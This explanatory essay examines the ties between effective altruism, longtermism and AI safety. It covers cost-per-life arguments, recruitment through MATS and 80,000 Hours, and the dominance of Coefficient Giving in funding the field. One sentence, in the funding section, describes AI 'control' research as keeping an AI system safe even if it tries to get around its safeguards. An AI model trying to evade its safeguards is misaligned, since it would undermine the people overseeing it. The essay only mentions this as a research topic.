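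Greaves and MacAskill also argue that the probabilities are not all that small. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet. A society that spends $1 billion to cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by 1 in 100,000 is acting on much better odds. The argument is weaker for individuals. A donor who gives $10,000 towards that billion changes the odds by about 1 in 10 billion, and they concede that few everyday decisions depend on a probability so low. They suspect that people's intuitions about tiny probabilities are unreliable, though critics might respond that people's estimates of such probabilities are unreliable too.

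The spending might also do harm. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have spread Christianity by force for the sake of the distant future and overlooked science entirely. They think it too pessimistic to say that AI safety work is as likely to backfire as to succeed. That is reasonable, but if only people alive now are counted, the argument holds only if success is more than slightly likelier than harm. Suppose the $1 billion has a 60 per cent chance of lowering the risk by 1 in 100,000 and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction falls to 1 in 500,000, and the cost of saving a living person rises from $12,500 to $62,500. If 100 trillion future people are counted too, the cost is still only $5 a life.

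### Later centuries are dangerous too

David Thorstad, a philosopher who edited *Essays on Longtermism* (2025) with Greaves and Jacob Barrett, has questioned the figure of 100 trillion future people. He accepts expected value and concern for future generations but disputes the arithmetic. Surviving this century does not guarantee a million years of safety, because humanity must also survive every century after it.

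Suppose every century carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction. If humanity survives this one, it can expect to last about ten centuries, counting the present one. At 10 billion lives a century, 100 billion lives are at stake, a thousandth of the earlier figure. Eliminating this century's risk would gain a tenth of them, or 10 billion. With a 20 per cent risk, humanity could expect only five centuries and 50 billion lives, and eliminating this century's risk would gain a fifth of them, again 10 billion. At any constant level of risk, making one century perfectly safe gains one century of life. On these assumptions, cutting the risk by a fixed amount, such as 1 in 100,000, is worth less in a more dangerous world, although people who think the world is very dangerous usually take the danger as a reason to value safety work more.

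The table shows what this does to the cost of saving a life.

| Cut in extinction risk from $1 billion | Counting only people alive now | Counting 100 trillion future people | Counting future people, with a 10 per cent risk every century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,250 | $0.10 | $100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $12,500 | $1 | $1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | $125,000 | $10 | $10,000 |

In the middle row of the last column, AI safety still beats malaria nets, but by a factor of about five instead of several thousand. If the true reduction is ten times smaller, malaria nets come out ahead.

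Thorstad also questions whether future populations would grow to fill the available space, as the largest estimates assume. Birth rates have tended to fall as societies become richer. A longtermist can answer the point about later risks by arguing that the present danger is unusual, and that humanity will be much safer once it has learned to manage its new technologies or has spread to other planets. Well-designed AI might even provide that safety. This answer would restore most of the lost value, but it makes an argument that was supposed to work under great uncertainty depend on a confident prediction about the distant future.

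### If AI is close

Many people who work on AI safety now say that they do not need longtermism. If AI could kill everyone within ten or twenty years, the victims would include them and their children, and ordinary concern for living people seems reason enough to act. According to a claim quoted in the discussion of *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, anyone who can cut existential risk by one percentage point for less than $234 billion saves lives more cheaply than GiveWell's top charities, whether or not future generations count. At GiveWell's current costs, the threshold would be between $280 billion and $440 billion.

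This is the same test as before in different units. A reduction in risk of 1 in 10,000 per $1 billion comes to $100 billion per percentage point, which passes, while 1 in 100,000 comes to $1 trillion, which fails. The post argues that giving AI safety a very high priority probably requires some concern for future people, even if an AI takeover is only a decade or two away. Longtermists are interested in how long the consequences of such an event would last, and even a near event can have consequences far into the future.

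Short timelines make the danger more pressing, but they are not evidence that money can reduce it. They rule out waiting, but they also leave less time for research to produce anything useful. They can even favour other causes in the short run. Coefficient Giving, for example, cites the rapid progress of AI as a secondary reason for spending its global health money faster, because safe and powerful AI could make the world so much richer that it needs less charity later.

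The argument based on concern for people alive today seems to fit recent opinion better than longtermism does. Between 2022 and 2024, the EA Survey's average rating for AI risk rose while agreement with longtermism fell slightly, so the spread of longtermism cannot easily explain the increase.

Dropping future generations from the argument also changes how long a delay in AI its supporters should accept. On Bostrom's figures, a longtermist should accept an extremely long delay for a small gain in safety. Someone who counts only people now living has to weigh the danger against the deaths from old age and disease that the delayed technology might have prevented, and might reasonably object to a delay of twenty years.

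## How people move from one community into the other

Some people change careers after reading the arguments about AI on their own, while others encounter the arguments through other people. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2024) opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus organisation, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and discovers web forums where people debate the future of AI. She decides to work on the risks, takes a job at a company that builds large language models, and reads safety papers from the forums in her spare time. Real careers can be similar. Kidd, one of the leaders of the MATS fellowship, organised an effective altruism group at the University of Queensland from 2018 to 2021 while studying physics there.

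### From a reading group to a job

Almost anyone can take the first step. Students decide for themselves whether to join a group or take a reading course, and donors, many of them effective altruists, cover most of the cost. Kairos, which grew out of the Centre for Effective Altruism, now provides most of the support for university AI safety groups. BlueDot Impact runs introductory courses. Jamie Bernardi, who used to run BlueDot's AI safety course, wrote in 2024 that people take such a course because they are already interested in the topic, so the organisers can't know which of their later steps the course caused.

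Career advice is more selective. According to 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), its advisers already prioritised people interested in AI before the organisation narrowed its focus that year. 80,000 Hours also recommends candidates to employers, and it counts 15 cases in which an employer hired someone it had not otherwise been considering.

Conference organisers choose among applicants too. Fodor and Tidmarsh, who sat on the committee of a regional effective altruism conference in Australia, surveyed attendees before the 2023 event and again six months later. *Case control survey of EAGx attendees* (2024) reported no change in their behaviour. Staff who oversee these events replied that the sample was probably too small, and that conferences are mainly meant to help people find jobs and collaborators, with much of the value coming from a few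 cases. If so, an average over all attendees would miss most of the effect, but the effect would also be hard to demonstrate.

A newcomer can post on the EA Forum and LessWrong and get detailed comments from people who work in the field. The Alignment Forum, an offshoot of LessWrong, admits only authors whom existing members trust. Transformer reports that the forum's moderators say a job in AI alignment is not enough to qualify.

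Many people then apply for a training fellowship. MATS pairs early-career researchers with mentors for twelve weeks, and looks for applicants who are ["genuinely committed to alignment, security, and responsible governance"](). In 2025 it offered fellows a $12,000 stipend, housing in Berkeley and help with travel.

According to MATS, fellows can stay for another six to twelve months, again with funding, if their mentor endorses them and reviewers who do not know their names approve their work, and about three quarters do.

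MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) describes the stages of admission for that summer's session. A language model first removed applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard, leaving 1,991 of 2,203. Language models then scored the remaining applications on research, technical and personal skills, and 804 people went through to the mentors. The mentors ranked 189 of them, and 126 received offers. The mentors, who volunteer their time, therefore make the final choice. MATS picks the mentors with the help of advisers whose names it keeps private.

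Applicants also had to rank the risks from AI, and MATS scored how closely each answer matched a reference ranking. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* (2026) reports that mentors ranked 15.1 per cent of the applicants in the top fifth on this score and 3.8 per cent of those in the bottom fifth. People who know the field well probably do better on this question and on everything else, so the score itself may explain little of the gap. Still, an applicant with an unusual but well-argued view of AI risk would presumably lose marks.

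Knowing the candidate matters even more in hiring. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that the most important signal was having worked with the candidate or heard a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recruiting for a small team, told Transformer that it is "just so much easier" to take on someone he already knows. Former MATS fellows also seem to value contacts. When MATS asked how the programme had helped them, 32 named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor.

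### The community as Ahmed and colleagues see it

Ahmed and colleagues argue that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", meaning a group with clearly defined shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They use qualitative methods to study how members build and maintain this community. They trace the origins of three ideas (effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety), analyse four sites where members develop the ideas and pass them on, and then review public criticism. Princeton CITP, the university centre where Ahmed presented the work in progress, says she and her colleagues were also investigating the everyday working practices of people in AI alignment.

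People move from one community into the other by four routes. The first is web forums and career advice, where newcomers learn what regular members take for granted and which jobs they admire. The second is forecasting. A forecast that powerful AI will arrive soon can change what a student thinks she should do with the next five years and which problems a researcher considers urgent. The third is AI safety research, which turns moral concern about catastrophe into technical problems that people can work on. The fourth is prize competitions. The prize money can attract outsiders, but the sponsor chooses the question and decides what counts as a good answer.

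Ahmed and colleagues' main claim is that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. This is plausible, since a forum post may lead a reader to a fellowship, where she writes a paper that is discussed in another forum post. Because members take jobs in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, their ideas also reach people who have never visited the forums.

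A study like this can show that such routes exist and how they work, but not how many people take them or what those people would have believed otherwise. Ahmed and colleagues also chose sites where the community is most visible, and deliberately left parallel communities such as AI ethics for others to study. Without a comparison, it is hard to know how unusual AI safety is. Climate scientists also share values, methods, conferences and prizes, and this is not evidence that they are wrong about the climate.

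Later writers have sometimes drawn stronger conclusions from the study than it can support. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites it as evidence that a culture "drives much of today's research" and policymaking. Showing this would require tracing particular decisions to the people and ideas behind them, and considering what else influenced those decisions.

### Persuasion or selection

Highly engaged effective altruists give AI higher priority than less engaged ones do. This difference could arise without anyone changing their mind, but a popular explanation within the movement is that people join because they care about poverty, encounter the arguments about AI and gradually come to prioritise it.

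Suppose 500 newcomers prioritise AI and another 500 prioritise reducing poverty. After a few years, 40 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second are still involved. The AI group now has 200 people and the poverty group has 100, so support for AI has risen from half to two thirds even though nobody changed their mind. This is a selection effect, a pattern that comes from who joined or stayed.

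Now suppose that 30 per cent of each group stay, leaving 150 people on either side, and that 50 of the poverty supporters are persuaded to switch. The result is again 200 to 100. Surveying only the people who remain would not show which of the two cases had occurred. Researchers would have to survey the same people twice and also find out what the people who left had believed.

Hurford and Barnett (2017), in *Have EA priorities changed over time*, matched 184 people who had taken the EA Survey in both 2015 and 2017. Of these, 36 promoted AI to a top or near-top priority and only 7 demoted it, a net gain of almost 16 percentage points. Poverty had a net loss of 8 people. Because the same people answered both surveys, departures cannot explain the change, and some effective altruists must have changed their minds about AI.

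Why they changed is less clear. In 2016, Open Philanthropy made AI a major priority and a computer program beat one of the world's best Go players, so members may have persuaded one another, responded to the news, or both. The 184 also kept taking the survey, so they may have been unusually open to the movement's arguments.

Hurford and Barnett also compared veterans with newcomers, but this was less informative. In 2017, people who had joined by 2013 favored AI more and poverty less than later recruits did, as we would expect if members shifted toward AI after joining. In 2015, however, newcomers favored poverty less than veterans did. The movement had evidently been attracting different kinds of people in different years.

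In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, 42 per cent of 1,944 respondents said they had changed causes since joining the movement, and most of those had moved away from global poverty. Of the people who chose the long-term future when allowed only one cause, 55 per cent had changed since joining, while 84 per cent of those who chose global poverty had not. The 55 per cent includes people who switched from one long-term cause to another, and all the answers depend on memory, but the results suggest that a good deal of persuasion happens after people join.

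There is also evidence for selection. In the same survey, people who had found effective altruism through 80,000 Hours were more likely to give AI a high priority, and those who had come through Giving What We Can were more likely to choose global poverty. Many people also leave. Rethink Priorities' *How long do EAs stay* puts retention at around 60 per cent. If the 1,000 imaginary newcomers were evenly split between AI and poverty, and 80 per cent of the AI supporters and 40 per cent of the poverty supporters stayed, 600 would remain and selection alone would have produced a two-thirds majority for AI. Nobody knows whether the real gap in retention is close to that large. But among members who said in 2019 that their interest in the movement had declined over the past year, disagreement about causes was the second most common reason.

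Part of the pattern may come from how surveys define engagement. A 2022 user survey by 80,000 Hours described a highly engaged person as someone who perhaps helps lead a group or works at an organisation aligned with effective altruism. If more of those jobs focus on AI than on poverty, people who care about AI will find it easier to qualify as highly engaged, whatever they thought when they joined.

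Better panel data would help, but little exists. According to Rethink Priorities' *Engagement*, the average respondent can be followed through only 1.3 surveys, largely because many people do not share an email address. People who lost interest would be the most informative, but they are also the least likely to fill in another survey.

### Whether fellowships make researchers or find them

Training programmes face the same problem. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, examined 17 of them in *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026) and found that none had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part. Many fellows might have entered the field anyway. In one survey, 30 per cent of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend, and people that keen would probably have found another way in. Thomas-Walters suspects that MATS may be measuring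 how well it selects people and reporting the result as the effect of its training.

Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants just above the admission cutoff with those just below it. The two groups should be nearly equal in ability, so a large difference in their later careers would probably be due to the programme. MATS's own data suggest this could work. In its overview of five sessions, MATS (2026) found that application materials explained at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, so small differences in score near the cutoff probably mean little. The 63 people on the 2026 waiting list would be a natural comparison group, though a small one, and she recommends pooling several programmes.

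One objection is that the comparison would leave out the fellows who matter most. If three people in a group of fifteen do most of the valuable work, the difference between the fifteenth and sixteenth applicants is of limited interest. Thomas-Walters answers that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. MATS says its main aim is to get talented people into the field sooner, which a count of eventual jobs would not capture. It also points to cases such as Apollo Research, whose chief executive says it would not exist without MATS. Such cases are good evidence that the programme sometimes makes a difference, but not of how often it does.

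Even when a fellow got her job because of MATS, the programme may not have added anyone to the field. If the employer would otherwise have hired someone equally good, the programme only changed who got the job. None of the 17 programmes has published evidence on whether this happens.

### 80,000 Hours turns to AI

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus on helping people work on the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but its view of the timing had changed. It now thought that AI companies might plausibly develop AGI by 2030, and that there was limited time to influence the outcome before laws and norms were settled.

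80,000 Hours kept its older articles online and still listed jobs outside AI, but raised its standard for including them. It said it would do little or no new research on careers unrelated to AI and less to build effective altruism in general. Later that year, it reported that it had also revived its headhunting service and started making videos. *80000 Hours pivots to AI*, written by someone young and new to the movement, said the change might be justified but objected to the lack of consultation.

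Someone who came to 80,000 Hours ten years ago might have been looking for a job in global health and discovered AI along the way. A visitor today is likely to see AI first, and visitors who aren't interested in it have less reason to stay. If other introductions to effective altruism change in the same way, more newcomers will be filtered by their interest in AI at the start, and fewer will need to be persuaded later.

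80,000 Hours says its values have not changed. It still wants people to compare problems by scale and consider whose welfare counts, and it thinks these habits are especially important in jobs where someone could accidentally do great harm, such as those at AI companies. The director of its web programme goes further, arguing that 80,000 Hours should keep encouraging people to join effective altruism. She reasons that nobody yet knows which work on AI will help, so the field needs people who can judge for themselves and change course. She says it also needs people who think in moral terms, because AI may raise new questions, such as whether AI systems deserve rights, and because money and power will tempt people to do the wrong thing. She believes effective altruism encourages both habits better than any existing alternative.

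There are reasonable objections to her argument. Research plans are more settled than they were, so the field may have less need for people who question everything. A new movement devoted to AI might also serve the purpose better, although she doubts that anyone could build one in time. She offers no measurements to support her impression that effective altruists reason more independently than others. One colleague who commented on her argument doubted that teaching the ideas achieves much by itself, and thought 80,000 Hours' material works mainly by finding people who already think this way and introducing them to one another.

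### Whether the path is widening

Far more people now try to enter the field. Transformer reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years. MATS accepted a third of its applicants in summer 2022 and about one in eighteen in summer 2026. These figures do not show whether the programme has become more open to people from outside effective altruism, because they do not record who belongs to the movement.

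Some of the figures are encouraging for outsiders. Taking part in more kinds of AI safety activity barely improved an applicant's chances, so a long record of courses and programmes does not seem necessary. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* (2026) shows that mentors ranked 19.6 per cent of applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation and 7.2 per cent of those without one. But few applicants had such a referee, and 140 of the 189 people whom mentors ranked did not.

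Knowing a mentor is a greater advantage. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* looked at 14 people who had trained with Neel Nanda, a well-known researcher and MATS mentor, and whose scores were too low to pass the central screening. They went through to the mentors anyway, and eight were ranked, compared with none of the 14 lowest-scoring applicants who had advanced in the usual way. Perhaps the training had revealed abilities that the scores missed, in which case the mentors were right to rely on it. But a talented applicant with equally low scores and no such connection would not have reached the mentors.

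The mentors also influence what kind of researcher enters the field. Of the 126 people who received offers in 2026, 107 had expressed interest in experimental research and 17 in policy and strategy (applicants could choose several). In the discussion of *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, which covers an earlier session, one reader argued that the fellows' interests reflected how MATS chose them, and that MATS could recruit more governance fellows by recruiting more governance mentors.

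The path is narrowest at the last step, getting hired. According to the 2025 interviews, a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise others limits how many people organisations can hire, even when they have the money. They therefore prefer candidates who need little guidance. AI may make this worse, because experienced engineers get more out of AI tools than beginners do, and employers expect to need fewer junior people for routine technical work within two to five years. Meanwhile, if the forecast of at least 2,000 fellowship graduates in 2026 is right, they will outnumber the 1,100 people counted in the whole field in 2025.

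With so many applicants for so few places, employers have more reason to rely on people they trust. Effective altruists could therefore keep an advantage in hiring even if they became a minority of applicants, because they already know more of the people who are hiring. Some of the organisations that MATS interviewed suggested four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates as a full fellowship does. Others wanted standard written evaluations from mentors. The trials would do more for applicants whom employers don't know, since the evaluations would help only people who had already found a mentor.

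## How a few funders shape the research

Donors largely determine whether a fellow finds a job outside the AI companies and what she works on once she has it. A foundation can pay people who already believe a research question is important and train their successors. After several years, this may have much the same effect as making researchers believe the question is important, which a foundation cannot do.

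### From an opinion to a literature

Early in 2025, Coefficient Giving's technical safety staff concluded that better AI models had made safety experiments easier to do, and that the field now lacked money and people more than ideas. They published a request for proposals describing the research they wanted. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the team gave $157 million through more than 200 grants in 2025, up from $46 million in 2024.

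Such requests also reach researchers who have no connection with effective altruism. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) told academics there that Coefficient Giving expected to spend $10 million to $30 million on health and wellbeing in an age of transformative AI. It added that this was not a call for new AI tools for particular health problems. A public health researcher who had planned to build one would therefore have a reason to study policy instead, whatever she thought of the funder's view of the future. The grants are also short. Coefficient's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance offered most grantees $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, so they would soon have to consider what the funder might want next.

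Later researchers use and build on the funded work. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists several examples. Coefficient supported Cybench and LAB-Bench, which evaluators use to test AI models for dangerous hacking and biological abilities before release. It also supported Redwood Research's early work on "control", which means keeping an AI system safe even if it tries to get around its safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute now works on control too. MATS received its first $250,000 in 2019, when it was a student side project, and its first cohort had five fellows. Today, the funder that pays for a fellow's training may well have given her mentor a grant too.

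Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient, had given the field $330 million by 2023. Campos and Schiff write in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that this money let it express "its strategic preferences and ideology" in many ways. MIRI's staff expected a sudden leap in AI abilities and thought making AI safe would be extremely hard. The people who gained influence from about 2015, including Karnofsky, expected gradual progress and were more hopeful about experiments on existing systems.

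Campos and Schiff also explain why a funder's opinions carry so much weight in this field. In the early years, applicants had no specialised degrees or proven records for funders to judge them by. Funders still have no good measure of success, because when a catastrophe doesn't happen, no one can tell which grant prevented it. A funder therefore has to judge its grants partly by the same theory of the future that led it to make them.

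Money affects methods as well as topics. One researcher interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* had to abandon a $300,000 neuroscience study of how people work with AI after losing a major grant. Another estimated that a paper based only on computation costs less than $1,000. A governance researcher complained that "the safety groups have money and presence". However, the survey found no significant difference between disciplines in how much a lack of funding held back research with human participants.

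Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, warns in his letter against the "strategic funder" trap, in which a foundation treats grantees almost like subcontractors. Coefficient is nevertheless taking more of the initiative itself. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment appeal, explains that Coefficient closed one request for proposals because its staff needed the time to develop strategy and find founders. Headhunting starts with the funder's idea of what is missing, so it gives strangers less chance than an open call does to suggest something the funder had not considered.

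Grantmaking is also becoming faster. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) says that a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after first speaking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient approved $10 million for him to set up an institute. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

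### Who gives how much

The best current list of donors is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform that raises money for AI safety projects. Besides Coefficient, it covers Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn began organizing his giving in 2019. It also includes Macroscopic, a Swiss foundation; Astralis, which pools money from donors in several countries; and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which makes quick grants to fill urgent gaps. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Lightcone Commons, which allocates several donors' money, are new to the list in 2026.

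| Funder | 2025 | Share | Expected 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | 72% | $1,000m | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0% | $250m | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | 11% | $200m | 11% |
| Macroscopic | $30m | 5% | $100m | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | – | $100m | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | 6% | $64m | 3% |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | 0% | $45m | 2% |
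| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | 3% | $40m | 2% |
| Others listed | $17m | 3% | $53m | 3% |

Each share is a funder's amount divided by the listed total for that year, $566 million for 2025 and about $1.85 billion for 2026. The shares are rough because some money is counted twice when funders give to one another, and because much of the 2026 money is only hoped for. By November the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI safety grants, and Longview had taken down the page that mentioned its $200 million target. Without the OpenAI Foundation, Coefficient's expected share would be 62 per cent.

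Even past funding is hard to measure. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (2026) credits Longview with about $30 million, half of Manifund's figure. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) found that 86 per cent of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $34 million, or about $29 million, went to AI. Coefficient has estimated that climate philanthropy in 2023 was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy in 2024. It put climate philanthropy at $9 billion to $15 billion, which implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety in 2024, before Coefficient doubled its own giving. If so, Manifund's total for 2025 is probably too low and Coefficient's share of it too high.

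The public database of Coefficient's grants can understate its spending, because grants often appear there late or not at all. The $160 million for Resolution was still missing in the autumn of 2026. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, may have relied on the database when it reported that Coefficient had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on transformative AI. Coefficient's own totals for technical safety, security and training are $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026.

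*Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (Jacco, 2025) first reported that effective altruist grantmaking had declined steadily since 2022. Jacco withdrew this conclusion after readers supplied figures for funders he had left out. One reader noted that Open Philanthropy's database might be missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks.

One foundation gives more philanthropic funding to AI safety than hundreds of other funders combined, though its exact share is less clear. In December 2024, *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now* attributed more than half of philanthropic AI safety funding to Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, which supplies most of Coefficient's money. Manifund's database of past grants, described in *Announcing Trace*, lists over 700 funders.

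### Five funders or one

Suppose that each funder who sees an unusual proposal has a 20 per cent chance of backing it. If five funders judge independently, the chance that all of them reject it is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, so the proposal has a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one backer. If the five share one judgment, the chance is 20 per cent, the same as with a single funder. If they share one judgment half the time and judge independently the other half, the chance is about 44 per cent.

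Real funders in AI safety are probably somewhere in between, and some have different priorities. Tallinn favours restrictions on AI, such as speed limits, liability laws and off-switches. Macroscopic supports work on the welfare of AI systems and on cooperation between them, and Astralis concentrates on Asia and Europe.

But separate funds often draw on the same people. Moskovitz provided $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. He and Tallinn also contribute to Lightcone Commons, where Yudkowsky is one of the evaluators. The advisory board of Schmidt Sciences, a foundation with no roots in effective altruism, includes Ajeya Cotra, who used to work at Coefficient, and the founder of the Tactical Opportunities Fund. Coefficient also advises dozens of other AI safety donors, so it influences more money than the table shows for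 it.

Jack Lewars's *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026) argues for several large funders with separate staff. Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where people asked "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" He says many grantees have no other funder that could take over if Coefficient withdrew. He runs a donor advisory firm and manages his own fund, and he acknowledges the conflict of interest.

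The strongest objection Lewars considers is the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic of several funders decides because any one of them can act alone. If a harmful project has a 5 per cent chance of fooling each funder, the chance that at least one of five independent funders backs it is 23 per cent. Having more funders therefore makes bad projects more likely to get funded, as well as good unusual ones. He replies that a handful of professional funders can compare notes, whereas a lone funder has nobody to talk it out of a mistake.

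Requiring two of the five funders to agree would be a reasonable compromise. The good proposal would then have a 26 per cent chance of being funded, still higher than with one funder, and the harmful one only about 2 per cent. Something like this happens already, because many of Coefficient's grantees want no single donor to supply more than a minority of their money. Requiring agreement causes delay, however, and funders who share their assessments too thoroughly stop being independent.

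Fewer funders can make large grants than small ones. Coefficient's recent grant to Redwood comes to more than $35 million a year, over half of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to give to everyone in 2026. A large laboratory may therefore have only one realistic funder, even when a student with a small project has ten. The student may still struggle to get funded. *We're building grantmaking.ai* points out that established funders are best suited to large grants, repeat grantees and people already in their networks. Grantmaking.ai's first round, aimed at smaller projects, drew 581 applications and funded 33 of them, at about $30,000 each.

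Small independent funders can also change what the largest one later supports. In August 2023, four people with Manifund budgets to spend at their own discretion gave $143,000 to Timaeus, a new research group. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) reports that Timaeus later merged with Resolution, the recipient of Coefficient's $160 million. Manifund chose this example to raise money and says little about its failed grants, but it is hard to see who else would have found Timaeus so early.

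### The FTX Future Fund

For most of 2022 the field had a second very large funder, so researchers whom Open Philanthropy had turned down could apply elsewhere. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, set up the Future Fund in February, with Nick Beckstead in charge. By August it had granted an estimated $32 million to AI safety projects. The grants ranged from $30,000 for prizes at a computer vision conference to $5 million for Ought, which was building an AI research assistant. Cornell University received $1.5 million for alignment theory.

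FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the fund closed. Grantees still waiting for their money did not get it. Many who had received a payment since mid-August had to return it in the bankruptcy, which was especially hard on anyone who had already hired staff or left a job. The estimate of $32 million may be too high, since some of the grants it includes were probably never paid in full.

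Lewars treats FTX as a warning about depending on Coefficient. The Future Fund supplied a fairly small part of the movement's money and still did enormous damage when it failed. By Manifund's figures, if Coefficient had stopped giving in 2025, the other funders would have had to give 3.6 times as much to keep the total unchanged. Nobody has accused Coefficient of fraud like Bankman-Fried's, but a fall in its donors' wealth or a change in their interests would be enough to cause trouble.

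The episode also shows that more funders do not automatically make a field safer. The Future Fund was the sort of additional large donor that Lewars recommends, and for a few months it reduced the field's dependence on Open Philanthropy. But it also exposed grantees to a new risk that few of them could have assessed. A second funder protects the field only if it is unlikely to fail at the same time as the first, and if grantees have not already spent money it may ask them to return.

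### The surge in mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study the internal parts of an AI model to work out what happens inside it. The field has attracted many young safety researchers in recent years, and people disagree about whether funders are the reason.

Transformer reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge "misguided" and attributed it to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". Researchers in natural language processing, the older academic study of how computers handle language, complain that newcomers ignore the established conferences and rediscover existing methods. If they are right, donors have funded some work that had already been done.

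Interpretability researchers Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe gave a more even-handed account in 2024. They joked that students needed advisers, adding, "Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." In their account, students, academics and donors all had reasons to favour the same subject. Some language researchers embraced the subject because so many students wanted supervision.

Other explanations do not involve grants. Interpretability offers visible results, appeals to people who like working out how things work, and does not always require access to a company's most advanced model. If a computational paper really can cost less than $1,000, a student can start without a grant. Funders with no particular loyalty to Anthropic have also taken an interest. Schmidt Sciences ran a call for interpretability proposals in 2026, and AI Forge, a programme of two US government research agencies,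 has run one too. These funders may have judged the subject promising for themselves, or followed a fashion that earlier grants helped to create.

Separating these explanations would require comparing the dates of grants with the dates of papers and of students' decisions to enter the subject. Hendrycks would have a much better case if papers multiplied only after the money arrived, and mainly among people who received it, than if the interest came first and grantmakers followed it. He makes no such comparison in his quoted remarks. Funders probably made the surge larger, but the claim that they started it remains unproven.

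Google DeepMind has since pulled back from some of its interpretability work. This may mean that interest had outpaced results, though one company's decision is weak evidence about the field. It does suggest that a large laboratory with its own money can change direction without waiting for donors to change their minds. A small non-profit with a two-year interpretability grant has less freedom to do so.

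### Paying when few others would

The donors' best defence is that for years the projects they supported would usually have had no other funding. When Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, very few other philanthropists took the risks seriously, and according to Transformer, US federal agencies still have limited interest in alignment research. A funder that enters an empty field will dominate it at first, whatever its intentions. Without this support, MATS, Redwood and the data published by Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress, might have appeared later or not at all.

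This is a good reason to be grateful for the early grants, but it does not make the funder's judgment reliable. Coefficient admits this, saying that it was slow to see that technical safety work had become more valuable and that it is glad the Tactical Opportunities Fund was already supporting some. It has also told other donors that it can usually find them grants two to five times as cost-effective as the next ones Good Ventures would make, partly because Good Ventures declines some good opportunities, including certain conservative policy groups. Its openness about these gaps suggests that it is not trying to keep its dominance.

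By Manifund's figures, Coefficient's share should fall from 72 per cent in 2025 to 54 per cent in 2026, even though its giving more than doubles. The OpenAI Foundation accounts for a little under half of that fall, and donors who were already involved or had similar concerns account for most of the rest. Wealth from Anthropic shares may soon add much more funding. Some grantees have already reduced their risk by taking money from several funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and an industry-backed fund among the research group's funders.

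These totals leave out most company and government money. The chipmaker NVIDIA has promised computing worth $250 million over five years for safety and security research in the UK. Counting that as $50 million a year would lower Coefficient's share by only about one percentage point. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has more than £27 million from companies and foundations. AI Forge offers American universities about $1.5 million per project.

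The largest unknown is how much AI companies spend on their own safety teams, since no reliable total exists. If they spent $1 billion a year between them, a figure chosen only for illustration, Coefficient's share of all the money would be about 35 per cent. But researchers outside the companies cannot apply for the internal budgets, and the OpenAI Foundation has no application process for safety work either, so these researchers' choice of funders has widened much less than one would expect from the totals.

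## Which AI risks researchers and governments attend to

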